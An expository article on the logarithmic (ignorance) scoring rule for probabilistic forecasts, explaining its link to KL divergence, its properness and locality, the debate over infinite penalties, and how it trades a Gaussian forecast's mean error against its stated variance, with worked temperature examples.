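# The logarithmic score for probabilistic predictions: Gaussian approximation, KL divergence and sensitivity to variance

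## How a probabilistic forecast is scored with a logarithm

The logarithmic score is used to grade forecasts that are probability distributions. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, or of the probability density if the outcome is a measured quantity such as a temperature. Lower scores are better. Meteorologists use the score to grade weather forecasts, and machine-learning researchers use it to grade models. The forecasting site Metaculus uses it on its users' predictions, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) mention in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a review of the field.

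An example shows why such a score is useful. Two forecasters predict tomorrow's noon temperature at the same airport. Both issue a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve fixed by a mean and a standard deviation. Both set the mean at 20°C, but one chooses a standard deviation of 1°C and the other 4°C. The temperature at noon turns out to be 23°C. The narrow forecast had put the chance of 23°C or more at about one in 740 and the wide forecast at better than one in five, so the wide forecast looks like the better guide to that day. Squared error, the standard score for a single-number forecast, does not reflect this difference. It is (y − m)², where y is the outcome and m is the forecast mean, so both forecasters score 9. They would tie at any other temperature too, because the formula does not include the spread.

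Bröcker and Smith (2006) point out in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that a forecast can give zero probability to everything that might actually happen and still tie with a perfect forecast on this measure, as long as the two means agree. Adding the forecast variance s² to the squared error makes matters worse, because a forecaster would then do best by always claiming to be certain. The narrow forecast would score 9 + 1 = 10 and the wide one 9 + 16 = 25, and the narrow forecast would win by the same 15 points whatever the outcome. The grader needs a rule that can penalize a stated spread for being too small as well as too large. Lindgren (2026) introduces the subject in the lecture notes *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* by explaining that rules that take account of the stated uncertainty let people compare models on more than their point predictions.

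### Probability density

Temperature is continuous, so the probability of any one exact value, such as 23.000…°C, is zero. A forecaster therefore describes the distribution by its density, q(y|x), which is probability per unit of the outcome. Here y is a possible outcome and x, the input, is whatever the forecaster knows about the case, such as the season or yesterday's pressure chart. The area under the density curve between two temperatures is the probability that the outcome falls between them. Over a short interval of width w around y, that area is roughly q(y|x) × w, and the total area under the curve is 1.

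A probability density can be greater than 1. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over half a degree has a density of 2, since 2 × 0.5 = 1, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1°C peaks at about 4. Density also depends on the units. Converting a forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8, because the same probability now covers 1.8 times as many degrees. A single density value is therefore hard to interpret by itself, but it is meaningful to compare two forecasts' densities at the same outcome in the same units.

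### The score

For one forecast and one outcome,

logarithmic score = −log q(y|x),

with natural logarithms unless a source says otherwise. When the outcome comes from a list of possibilities, q is an ordinary probability. Take a forecast of 60% dry, 30% rain and 10% snow. If the day is dry the score is −log 0.6 = 0.51, if it rains 1.20, and if it snows 2.30. Only the probability of what happened counts. Had the forecaster split the other 40% differently between rain and snow, a dry day would still have scored 0.51. Bröcker and Smith call scores with this property local.

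With a list of outcomes, the score is never below zero, and it is zero only when the forecast gave 100% to the outcome that happened. The score has no upper limit. An outcome with forecast probability zero gets an infinite score, which makes any average that includes it infinite. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, accept this and fault the forecast, because a forecaster should not report the improbable as impossible. This can happen when forecasters get probabilities by counting computer simulations. If all 51 runs of a weather model come out warmer than average, the raw count gives "colder than average" a probability of zero. Roulston and Smith use a method they describe as crude, adding one fictitious run and splitting it evenly between the two possibilities. This raises the probability of "colder than average" to 0.5/52, or just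 under 1%, so a colder-than-average day scores 4.64.

For a continuous outcome, the formula is the same and q is the probability density. Waghmare and Ziegel cover both cases with a single definition, which takes the density relative to a count of outcomes in the discrete case and to length along the number line in the continuous case. For a Gaussian forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the score when the outcome is y is ½ log(2πs²) + (y − m)²/(2s²). This formula is enough to score the two temperature forecasters on the 23°C day and on a milder one.

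| Reading | Narrow forecast (s = 1): density | Score | Wide forecast (s = 4): density | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23°C | 0.0044 | 5.42 | 0.075 | 2.59 |
| 20.5°C | 0.352 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 2.31 |

The wide forecast scores better on the first day and the narrow one on the second. Neither spread is certain in advance to score better, and one day's score can't show which forecaster better estimates how much the temperature varies, so in practice graders average the score over many cases.

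A density can exceed 1, so the score for a continuous forecast can be negative, and zero is no longer the best possible score. For example, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over half a degree scores −log 2 = −0.69 if the temperature lands inside that half degree. Converting to Fahrenheit adds log 1.8, about 0.59, to every forecaster's score, which can turn a negative score positive without changing the quality of the forecast.

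### What a difference in score means

The conversion adds the same 0.59 to both sides, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Differences are the part worth reading, and they have an exact meaning. Suppose forecast A scores Δ lower than forecast B on the same outcome. Then

Δ = −log q_B(y|x) + log q_A(y|x) = log [q_A(y|x) / q_B(y|x)],

and taking exponentials, q_A(y|x) = e^Δ × q_B(y|x). Forecast A gave the outcome e^Δ times the density that forecast B gave it. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2015) spell out this reading in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*. On the 23°C day the gap between the two forecasters is 2.83, and e^2.83 is about 17: the wide forecast gave the actual temperature 17 times the density. On the 20.5°C day the gap is 1.27 in favour of the narrow forecast, a factor of 3.6.

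These differences are in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2. A one-bit advantage means a forecast gave the outcome twice the probability or density that the other did. Dividing nats by log 2 ≈ 0.693 converts them to bits, so one nat is about 1.44 bits.

A small average gap in log score can become large in total, because the logarithms of the density ratios add from case to case while the ratios themselves multiply. If forecast A beats forecast B by an average of 0.1 nats over 100 days, the product of A's hundred densities is e^10, or about 22,000, times the product of B's, even though the ratio on a typical day is only 1.1. Whether an average gap of 0.1 nats matters depends on how many forecasts someone will make and what is at stake in each.

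The same ratio appears in betting. In an undated explainer, *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*, Roulston imagines a casino that sets its odds from one forecast and a gambler who spreads all their money over the possible outcomes in proportion to another. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by q_gambler/q_casino, which is again e^Δ. Roulston and Smith worked out a real case with nearly two years of temperatures at London's Heathrow airport, starting in February 1999. Each day's forecast gave the probability that the temperature would be above or below the average for the time of year. Someone with no forecast says 50%, which scores exactly one bit. Forecasts from the 51 simulations of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts averaged about 0.63 bits up to three days ahead. The difference of 0.37 bits is a factor of 2^0.37 = 1.29, so a gambler betting at even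 odds in proportion to those forecasts could have expected to grow their money by 29% per bet. At nine days ahead, the average score was back to one bit, so the forecasts no longer gave the gambler an advantage.

### Forecasts from a model with uncertain parameters

In much of statistics and machine learning, the forecast density comes from a fitted model. The model's parameters are adjustable numbers, such as the slope of a line or the weights of a neural network, and the data narrow down their values without determining them exactly. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution over the possible parameter values and updates it with the data to get the posterior distribution. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes the posterior as the learner's state of knowledge.

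Each parameter setting θ gives its own forecast density q(y|x, θ). The posterior predictive distribution averages them all, with weights from the posterior:

q(y|x) = ∫ q(y|x, θ) π(θ | data) dθ,

where π(θ | data) is the posterior density. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) states the assumption behind the formula: for someone who knew θ exactly, the training data would add nothing further to the prediction of y. The integral rarely has an exact solution for a large model. The practical substitute is to draw M parameter settings from the posterior, or to train M separate models, and take the plain average of the M densities.

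Suppose a model treats the noon temperature as an unknown level θ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2°C, and three draws from the posterior put θ at 18, 20 and 22. (Real work needs far more than three draws.) If the temperature turns out to be 23°C, the three densities at that value are 0.009, 0.065 and 0.176. The forecaster first averages them to get 0.083, then takes the negative logarithm to get a score of 2.49, where lower is better. Using only the central estimate, θ = 20, would have scored 2.74. If the temperature is exactly 20°C, the central estimate does better, scoring 1.61 against 1.92. Averaging over draws widens the forecast, which worsens the score when the central estimate is right.

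The width has two sources. One is noise in the outcome itself, which would remain if the forecaster knew the parameters perfectly. In astronomy, the setting of the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), instrument noise and the random arrival of photons would scatter repeated measurements of the same star. The other source is uncertainty about the parameters, which makes the draws disagree about where the centre lies. Machine-learning papers call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the parameter part epistemic uncertainty. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) gives the standard sum, which follows from the law of total variance:

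predictive variance = average noise variance + variance of the means across draws.

In the three-draw example, the noise contributes a variance of 2² = 4, and the means 18, 20 and 22 have a variance of 2.67. The total is 6.67, which gives a standard deviation of 2.6°C, compared with 2°C from the noise alone. More data would usually shrink the 2.67 but leave the 4 unchanged. The textbook's example is a special case, a linear model whose posterior predictive is exactly Gaussian, so the mean and total variance describe it completely. An average of several bell curves with different centres is generally not a bell curve, and the mean and variance then leave out part of its shape.

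### Names, signs and history

The same quantity has many names. Meteorologists call it the ignorance score. People who build classifiers tend to call it log loss, and elsewhere in machine learning it is usually called negative log predictive density or negative log-likelihood. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, lists negative log-likelihood among its metrics, averaged over the test cases and marked "lower is better". LessWrong's *Scoring Rules* uses the term "surprisal".

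Without the minus sign, the average is the test log-likelihood, which *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) defines as the log predictive density averaged over held-out data, meaning data not used to fit the model. Higher is then better. Both signs are in current use, but Waghmare and Ziegel report that most of the more recent literature on scoring rules prefers lower-is-better. They also warn that "score" in statistics often means the gradient of a log density, which is a different quantity. Numbers from two papers are directly comparable only if they use the same sign, logarithm base and outcome units.

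The rule goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good's 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*. Two years earlier, Glenn Brier had proposed a squared-error score for probabilities, looking for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. According to Bröcker and Smith, Good even suggested that the funding of Britain's Met Office should vary with the score. Roulston and Smith gave the score the name "ignorance" half a century later. In their interpretation, one person knows the outcome and has to tell another, who has only the forecast, using a code that gives shorter codewords to likelier outcomes. The best such code needs −log₂ q bits for an outcome with forecast probability q. The score is called ignorance because this is the information the second person lacked.

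Gneiting and Raftery (2005) brought together scattered work on scoring rules in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which appeared first as a University of Washington technical report and then, in 2007, as an article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. They treated higher scores as better, whereas later work usually treats lower scores as better. They organised the work around properness, the requirement that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. For the logarithmic score, they linked the expected loss in score from reporting anything else to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory.

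## Why the average score is a Kullback-Leibler divergence

A forecaster believes that tomorrow has a 60% chance of being dry, 30% of rain and 10% of snow, but considers reporting bolder probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Weighting each score by the forecaster's own probabilities gives the honest report an expected score of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90. The bold report has a worse expected score of 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 1.90 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 1.00, because its worse scores on rainy and snowy days outweigh its better score on a dry day.

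Some plausible-looking rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Suppose the penalty were one minus the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. The honest report would then receive an average penalty of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, while a report of "100% dry" would average only 0.40. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, note that the quadratic score, the general form of Brier's, would have the same flaw without the correction term in its formula.

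A score is proper if forecasting the true distribution, whatever it is, gives an expected score at least as good as any other forecast's. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Squared error on the forecast mean is proper but not strictly proper, which is why the narrow and wide temperature forecasts tied under it. The Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast mean and variance, is also proper but not strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956.

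### The proof

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and the proof needs only one fact about logarithms: log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. (The line u − 1 touches the curve log u at that point and lies above it everywhere else.) Take a single case, so that the input x can be left out, and let p be the true density and q the forecast density. Put u = q(y)/p(y) and average over outcomes drawn from p:

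E_p[log(q/p)] ≤ E_p[q/p − 1] = ∫ q(y) dy − 1 ≤ 0,

where the integral runs over the outcomes that p allows. The last step holds because q integrates to 1 in total, and some of its probability may lie on outcomes that p rules out. Reversing the sign gives

KL(p||q) = ∫ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] dy ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the forecast. By Gibbs' inequality, it is zero only when q equals p, ignoring differences on sets of outcomes with probability zero.

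To get from there to the score, add and subtract log p inside the expectation:

E_p[−log q] = E_p[−log p] + E_p[log p − log q] = H(p) + KL(p||q).

The entropy H(p) is the expected score from reporting the true distribution p. It is the lowest, and therefore best, expected score a forecaster can have. The KL divergence is the increase in expected score from reporting q when the truth is p. In the weather example, the entropy is 0.90 and the KL divergence from the forecaster's beliefs to the bold report is 0.10.

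The order of the two distributions matters. KL(p||q) averages over the true distribution p, so a forecast q that gives a likely outcome very little probability receives a large penalty, and one that gives a possible outcome zero probability receives an infinite penalty. Swapping truth and forecast in the weather example changes the divergence from 0.105 to 0.092. KL belongs to a family of measures called φ-divergences, which also includes the total variation and Hellinger distances. Waghmare and Ziegel report that KL is the only member of that family that corresponds to a proper score, so a grader can't measure total variation, for example, by averaging a proper score over outcomes.

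### What the proof assumes

The true distribution and the forecast must both have densities with respect to the same reference measure. Rainfall breaks this condition if we treat it as purely continuous, because many days have exactly zero rain and an ordinary density gives any single point zero probability. The usual remedy is to give "no rain" its own probability and use a density for positive amounts.

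*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* cites two papers from 2005 which showed that a forecaster who predicts discrete data with a continuous distribution can improve the score without limit. Suppose a station records temperatures to the nearest whole degree. A forecaster could spread probability evenly over 20 whole-number readings and put each share in a spike a thousandth of a degree wide. The density at every reading would be 50 and the score −3.91, far better than any smooth forecast of ordinary weather could achieve. With spikes a millionth of a degree wide, the score would be −10.8. Yet the forecaster knows only that tomorrow's temperature will fall within a range of 20 degrees. Scoring the probability of each rounded reading, instead of the density there, prevents this.

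The entropy must also be finite, a condition that Buchweitz and colleagues state. Otherwise the true distribution may have an infinite expected score, and bad forecasts can have the same infinite score. This happens, for example, if the outcome is a whole number n ≥ 2 with probability proportional to 1/(n log² n). Gaussian distributions and finite lists of outcomes never have this problem.

### Averaging over inputs

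Forecasters rarely face the same case twice. Each case has its own input x and its own true density p(y|x). Applying the single-case result at each x and then averaging over the input distribution gives

expected score = E_x[H(p(·|x))] + E_x[KL(p(·|x)||q(·|x))].

The first term doesn't contain q, so it is the same for every forecaster who faces the same cases. Subtracting one expected score from another cancels this term and leaves the difference in average KL divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel give a general theorem for proper scores, including this one, that the average score is lowest when the forecast equals p(·|x) at every input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood minimises the same average, with the training data in place of the input distribution.

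The expected raw score is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution. For a Gaussian truth with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), and this is the expected score of a perfect forecast. At an airport where the temperature varies around its true mean with a standard deviation of 1°C, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 1.42. At another, where the standard deviation is 4°C, it has an expected score of 2.81. A forecaster who averages 1.90 at the first airport is 0.48 nats worse than a perfect forecast there, but still has a much lower, and so better, raw score than a perfect forecaster at the second. At σ = 0.1°C, a perfect forecast has an expected score of −0.88, which can't be a KL divergence because KL divergences are never negative.

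Changing the outcome from y to cy, for any positive c, adds log c to every score, just as the conversion to Fahrenheit added log 1.8. Only the entropy term changes. The KL divergences, and therefore the differences between forecasters, stay the same because they depend only on the ratio p/q, which rescaling leaves unchanged. This matters when reading machine-learning papers, because researchers often divide outcomes by their standard deviation before fitting. If that standard deviation was 8°C, scores in the rescaled units are log 8 = 2.08 lower than scores in degrees.

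### The mix of cases

Averaging over x can change which forecaster scores better. For example, forecaster 1 might have a KL divergence of 0.1 in region A and 0.9 in region B, while forecaster 2 has 0.4 in both.

| Mix of cases | Forecaster 1: average KL | Forecaster 2: average KL |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 30% A, 70% B | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Forecaster 1 wins by 0.22 on the first mix and loses by 0.26 on the second, though neither forecaster has changed any forecasts. The ranking reverses when region A makes up 62.5% of the cases. Strict properness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the true distribution p(·|x) would win on every mix, and neither forecaster has it. When the forecasts will be used on a different mix of cases from the test, the scores for each region are more useful than the overall average, because a user can reweight them.

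### Estimating the average from test data

Outside simulations, nobody knows p, so nobody can calculate the expected score. A grader has only a test set of N cases with known outcomes. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* treats the average score on the test set as an estimate of the expected score. If the cases are independent draws from the population of interest, the average converges to the expected score as N grows, even for a badly misspecified model, meaning one whose family of distributions does not contain the true one. If the scores also have a finite variance, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the N scores divided by √N, and the average plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95% interval for the expected score.

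Under the paper's rule, one model counts as better than another only if their intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious and wastes information. Suppose two models face the same 400 cases, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, so each average has a standard error of 0.06. Model 1 leads by 0.08, but the intervals overlap across two-thirds of their width, so neither model counts as better.

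We can subtract the two scores case by case. If the correlation between them is 0.95, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 × √(2 × 0.05) = 0.38 and their average has a standard error of 0.019. The lead is then 0.08 ± 0.04 (two standard errors), which is fairly good evidence that model 1 is better on cases like these.

Different forecasters' scores on the same cases usually rise and fall together because they share a term. The score on a single case is the sum of −log p(y|x), which measures how surprising the outcome was under the true distribution p, and log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)], which depends on the forecast q. An outcome that is unlikely under p raises every forecaster's score through the first term. Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's cancels this term exactly, even if the grader doesn't know p. The scores aren't always positively correlated, though. A very narrow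 and a very wide forecast can each do well on cases where the other does badly, and then the differences vary more than either set of scores. The paired standard error is still the right one, because it measures the uncertainty in the average difference.

Both calculations assume independent cases. Consecutive days of weather are not independent, so 400 of them carry less information than 400 scattered days. Waghmare and Ziegel list several methods for testing score differences, including the widely used Diebold-Mariano test, which allows for dependence between successive differences. No formula can correct for an event that is missing from the test set. If a forecast gives a one-in-a-million probability to an event that happens once in 1,000 cases, the error adds about 0.006 to the expected score, but a test set of 400 cases has about a two-in-three chance of not containing the event.

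In a simulation, the experimenter knows p and can estimate the KL divergence directly. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) generated random classification problems from a neural network, trained other models on samples from them, and averaged log(p/q) over test cases. They point out that this average differs from the usual average score only by an amount that the model cannot affect. An ordinary network had an estimated divergence of 0.129 when it predicted one label at a time. Unlike a raw score, this estimate can be read on a scale that starts at zero.

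### When the truth is uncertain

Zero is nonetheless too much to ask of a model with limited data. A Bayesian forecaster has a posterior distribution over possible truths, and each possible truth f implies its own outcome density p_f. The sensible aim is to make the KL divergence small on average over f. Let p̄ be the average of the densities p_f, which is the posterior predictive. Then

E_f[KL(p_f||q)] = E_f[∫ p_f log(p_f/p̄) dy] + E_f[∫ p_f log(p̄/q) dy].

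In the second integral, only the factor p_f depends on f, and its average is p̄. The whole expression becomes

E_f[KL(p_f||q)] = E_f[KL(p_f||p̄)] + KL(p̄||q).

The forecaster controls only the last term and can make it zero by reporting q = p̄, so the posterior predictive is the best report available. The other term measures how much the possible truths differ from one another. It is a lower bound on the total, and only more data can be expected to reduce it.

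In the temperature model with three equally likely levels, 18, 20 and 22°C, and noise of 2°C, reporting the Gaussian centred on 20°C gives an average KL divergence of 0.33 nats. The posterior predictive gives about 0.25 nats, the lowest average possible without knowing the level. Using the central estimate therefore adds about 0.08 nats per forecast.

The floor applies to the average over possible truths. If the level is 20, the central estimate is exactly right and has a divergence of zero, so it beats the posterior predictive, but the forecaster has no way of knowing that the level is 20. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that a measure of uncertainty based on one fixed truth can be small where data are sparse, simply because a prediction happened to be close to that truth. Their decomposition covers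 a wider class of losses and has three parts: the noise that would remain if f were known, the spread of the possible truths, and what they call the deployment gap, which under the logarithmic score is KL(p̄||q).

The formula requires the posterior that follows from the real data-generating process. People tend to confuse this with a fitted model's posterior, but the two agree only if the model has the right prior and noise distribution and the computation is exact. Otherwise, the model's posterior predictive is just another candidate q, and some other forecast may well score better.

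A forecaster who is unsure about f, and whose beliefs are the posterior, minimises their own expected score by reporting p̄. If honesty means reporting one's beliefs, this suggests that Buchweitz and colleagues are too strict when they say that proper scores formally guarantee honest forecasting only in the rare case where the forecaster knows the true distribution for certain. But Buchweitz and colleagues are right that a forecaster with mistaken beliefs isn't guaranteed the best score in reality.

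A good score is also weak evidence that a model has the right posterior over its parameters. The score depends on the parameters only through q(y|x), and different beliefs can lead to the same q. Suppose one analyst is certain that the level is 20 and the noise variance is 2. Another thinks the noise variance is 1 and has a Gaussian posterior for the level with mean 20 and variance 1. Both forecast a Gaussian with mean 20 and variance 2, so they get the same score on any single outcome. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* reports experiments in which the approximation with the better score has the worse parameter posterior.

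### Locality

Many scores are proper, but the logarithmic score is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability or density assigned to the actual outcome. Bernardo (1979) proved in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* that it is the only smooth score with both properties, up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant. Bröcker and Smith reached much the same conclusion for weather variables.

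For a list of three outcomes, a short argument is enough. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, reproduces it from work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. Let f(q) be the score when the outcome had forecast probability q. The expected score is

p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(1 − q₁ − q₂).

If the score is proper, this has its minimum at q₁ = p₁ and q₂ = p₂, so both derivatives are zero there. That gives p₁f′(p₁) = p₃f′(p₃) and p₂f′(p₂) = p₃f′(p₃). Since these equations must hold for any three probabilities that sum to one, u f′(u) must be the same constant for every u between 0 and 1, so f(u) is a multiple of log u plus a constant. McCutcheon shows that the result holds without assuming that f is differentiable. It requires at least three outcomes. With two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every score is local, including Brier's squared error,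 which is also proper.

The theorem also relies on a strict sense of "local". Waghmare and Ziegel describe proper scores that use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome as well as its height. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which is useful for models whose densities are known only up to a constant factor.

McCutcheon defends locality as a virtue with an example. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails, and both may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks one in two, so their probabilities for heads, tails-then-six and tails-then-no-six are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The coin lands heads. Under the quadratic score, where lower is better, Amy gets 0.140 and Beatrice 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die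 that nobody rolled. Under the logarithmic score both get 0.36, because they gave heads the same probability.

*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) adds a requirement called aggregation coherence, which means that scoring a detailed forecast should give the same total as scoring a coarse forecast and then the detail within it. In the weather example, rain had a probability of 0.3. A forecaster could instead give a 40% chance of rain or snow, and a 75% chance of rain if either falls. When it rains, the two stages score −log 0.4 − log 0.75 = 0.916 + 0.288 = 1.204, the same as −log 0.3. The quadratic score gives 0.86 in one step and 0.845 in two. Polson and Zantedeschi have in mind economic data, where incomes may be reported in brackets or with the top values cut off. They worry that comparisons between models would otherwise depend on how someone grouped the categories.

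The argument against locality is that a local score gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome. Suppose two forecasts give the same density to 23°C, but one has most of its remaining probability around 22°C and the other around 10°C. If the temperature is 23°C, they get the same score, although someone who had planned for 22°C would have been much better prepared than someone who had planned for 10°C. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for closeness. It integrates the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and a step function at the outcome, and Waghmare and Ziegel list this sensitivity to distance as one of its advantages.

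Rewarding closeness also has awkward consequences. Suppose a forecast spreads half its probability evenly over 0 to 2°C and half over 8 to 10°C. An outcome of 1°C has a CRPS of 2.08. An outcome of 5°C, to which the forecast gave no probability, has a better score of 1.83 because it is nearer the middle. That may suit someone who cares only about the size of the error, but it is strange if the aim is to test whether the forecast described the possibilities correctly. The local score seems better for that purpose. The choice of score matters even with unlimited data, because proper scores can still rank imperfect forecasters differently.

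### The dispute over infinite penalties

The economist Reinhard Selten thought the logarithmic score unsuitable for practical use. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, Selten (1998) objected that under this score it is "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable that then happens. He also argued that there is usually no good theoretical reason to put a tiny probability at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference can decide a comparison between two theories. Shuford and his co-authors had raised a similar concern in education, asking how a teacher could give a student a mark of minus infinity.

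Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, defended the logarithmic score to meteorologists, some of whom still resisted it. He showed with elementary mathematics that it is the only score that is additive, local and strictly proper. He also showed that for forecasts of a single event, the Brier score is a second-order approximation to the logarithmic score.

The approximation is poor for rare events, where supporters of the Brier and logarithmic scores disagree. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%. The Brier score penalizes this error exactly as much as a forecast of 50.99% when the true probability is 50%, because the gap is 0.99 percentage points in both cases. The KL divergence is about 0.036 for the first error and 0.0002 for the second. An insurer who prices a one-in-100 flood as a one-in-10,000 flood collects a hundredth of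 the premium it needs. The logarithmic weighting is clearly closer to the real cost for that insurer, though the Brier weighting may be good enough for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

McCutcheon answers Selten directly on zero probabilities. He argues that an unlimited penalty is fair because a forecaster who gives an event no chance should be willing to bet against it at any odds and any number of times, and would lose without limit if it kept happening. Forecasters can easily avoid this penalty by giving the event a tiny probability instead of zero. Even if they give it one chance in a trillion and it happens, the penalty is only about 40 bits, or 28 nats. He also says that errors in tiny probabilities hardly matter on average when the events are really that rare. If a coin lands on its edge once in a million tosses, a forecaster's average score worsens by less than 0.00001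 nats per toss if they say 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁶.

That reply works for the expected score but less well for a small test set. Suppose model 1 leads model 2 by 0.1 nats on each of 99 cases, and that the hundredth outcome has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under model 1 and 10⁻⁵ under model 2. Model 1 scores 11.5 nats worse than model 2 on the last case, which more than cancels its lead of 9.9 nats. One event has decided the ranking, through two probabilities that neither modeller had much basis for choosing. Selten's objection has some merit here, and the paired standard error would at least show how fragile the ranking is.

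Capping the score at, say, 5 nats (the score for a probability of 0.67%) would keep it finite, but the score would no longer be strictly proper. This follows from the uniqueness theorem, because a capped score is still local. For example, a forecaster who believes that snow has a 0.5% chance would score 5 nats if it snowed, whether they reported 0.5% or zero. Reporting zero lets them add that 0.5% to the other outcomes, which improves their score whenever one of those happens. The cap therefore gives forecasters an incentive to call rare events impossible.

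## How the score weighs the mean against the variance

A Gaussian forecast gives some density to every possible outcome, so its logarithmic score is always finite. The score can still be very bad if the forecaster states too small a standard deviation. The formula from the temperature example is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density, exp[−(y − m)²/(2s²)] / √(2πs²):

score = ½ log(2πs²) + (y − m)²/(2s²).

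The first term, log s + 0.92, depends only on the stated spread s, so doubling s adds 0.69 to the score whatever the outcome. The second term is half the square of the error, with the error measured in units of s. An error equal to s adds 0.5, an error of three times s adds 4.5, and an error of ten times s adds 50. On the 23°C day, both temperature forecasters were wrong by 3°C. The one who had stated a spread of 1°C scored 0.92 for spread and 4.5 for error, and the one who had stated 4°C scored 2.31 for spread and 0.28 for error.

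Doubling the formula and dropping the constant log 2π gives the Dawid-Sebastiani score, log s² + (y − m)²/s². *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) derives this expression as a loss for training neural networks.

Narrowing the stated spread by 1% lowers the first term by about 0.01 and raises the second by about 2% of its value. Narrowing therefore helps as long as the second term is below ½, which means the error is smaller than the stated spread. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) expresses this as a derivative. If v = s² is the stated variance and e is the error, the score changes with v at the rate (v − e²)/(2v²), which is negative when e² is larger than v. For a single outcome, the best spread equals the size of the error, but forecasters don't know the error in advance, so they have to choose the spread that does best on average.

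### The best spread

Let the true distribution have mean μ and variance σ², and let b = m − μ be the forecaster's bias. The error y − m is the random part y − μ minus b. The random part averages zero, so the average squared error is σ² + b², and

expected score = ½ log(2πs²) + (σ² + b²)/(2s²).

The formula uses only the mean and variance of the truth, so it holds even if the truth is not Gaussian. *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) proves, for forecasts of how much financial returns vary, that an expression of this form has a single minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero leaves one solution, and here it is

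s² = σ² + b².

A biased forecaster should therefore state a variance larger than the true one. Suppose the temperature varies around its true mean with a standard deviation of 2°C and a forecaster's mean is always 1.5°C too high. Stating a standard deviation of 2°C gives an expected score of 2.39. The best standard deviation to state is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5°C, which gives 2.34. Correcting the mean and stating 2°C would give 2.11, so widening the forecast removes only a small part of the penalty for the bias. It removes much more when the bias is large. A bias of 3σ adds 4.5 nats to the expected score if the forecaster states σ, but only 1.15 if the forecaster states the best standard deviation.

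A forecaster who knew their bias would correct it. Widening the forecast is appropriate when the error in its mean varies unpredictably from case to case, and b² is then the average square of that error.

The root mean squared error is r = √(σ² + b²). At the best spread, s = r, the expected score is log r + 1.42. Halving r therefore gains log 2 = 0.69 nats, whether the error falls from 4°C to 2°C or from 0.4°C to 0.2°C, provided the forecaster also halves the stated spread. Halving the errors but keeping the old spread gains only 0.375 nats, and halving the spread without reducing the errors loses 0.81.

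The forecaster with the more accurate mean can therefore have the worse score. Forecaster A has a root mean squared error of 1.0 and states a spread of 1.0, for an expected score of 1.42. Forecaster B has an error of only 0.8 but states a spread of 0.4, for an expected score of 2.00. If B had stated 0.8, it would have won with 1.20. B would have beaten A with any spread between 0.53 and 1.40, so it only needed to be less overconfident.

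Varying the spread from case to case can also improve the score. Suppose r is 1°C on half the days at a site and 4°C on the other half, and a forecaster can tell the two kinds of day apart. Stating a spread of 1°C or 4°C on the right days gives an average score of 2.11, while the best constant spread, 2.9°C, gives 2.49. The forecast means are the same in both cases, so the squared error is also the same and does not reflect the difference of 0.38 nats.

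### A test of whether confidence is earned

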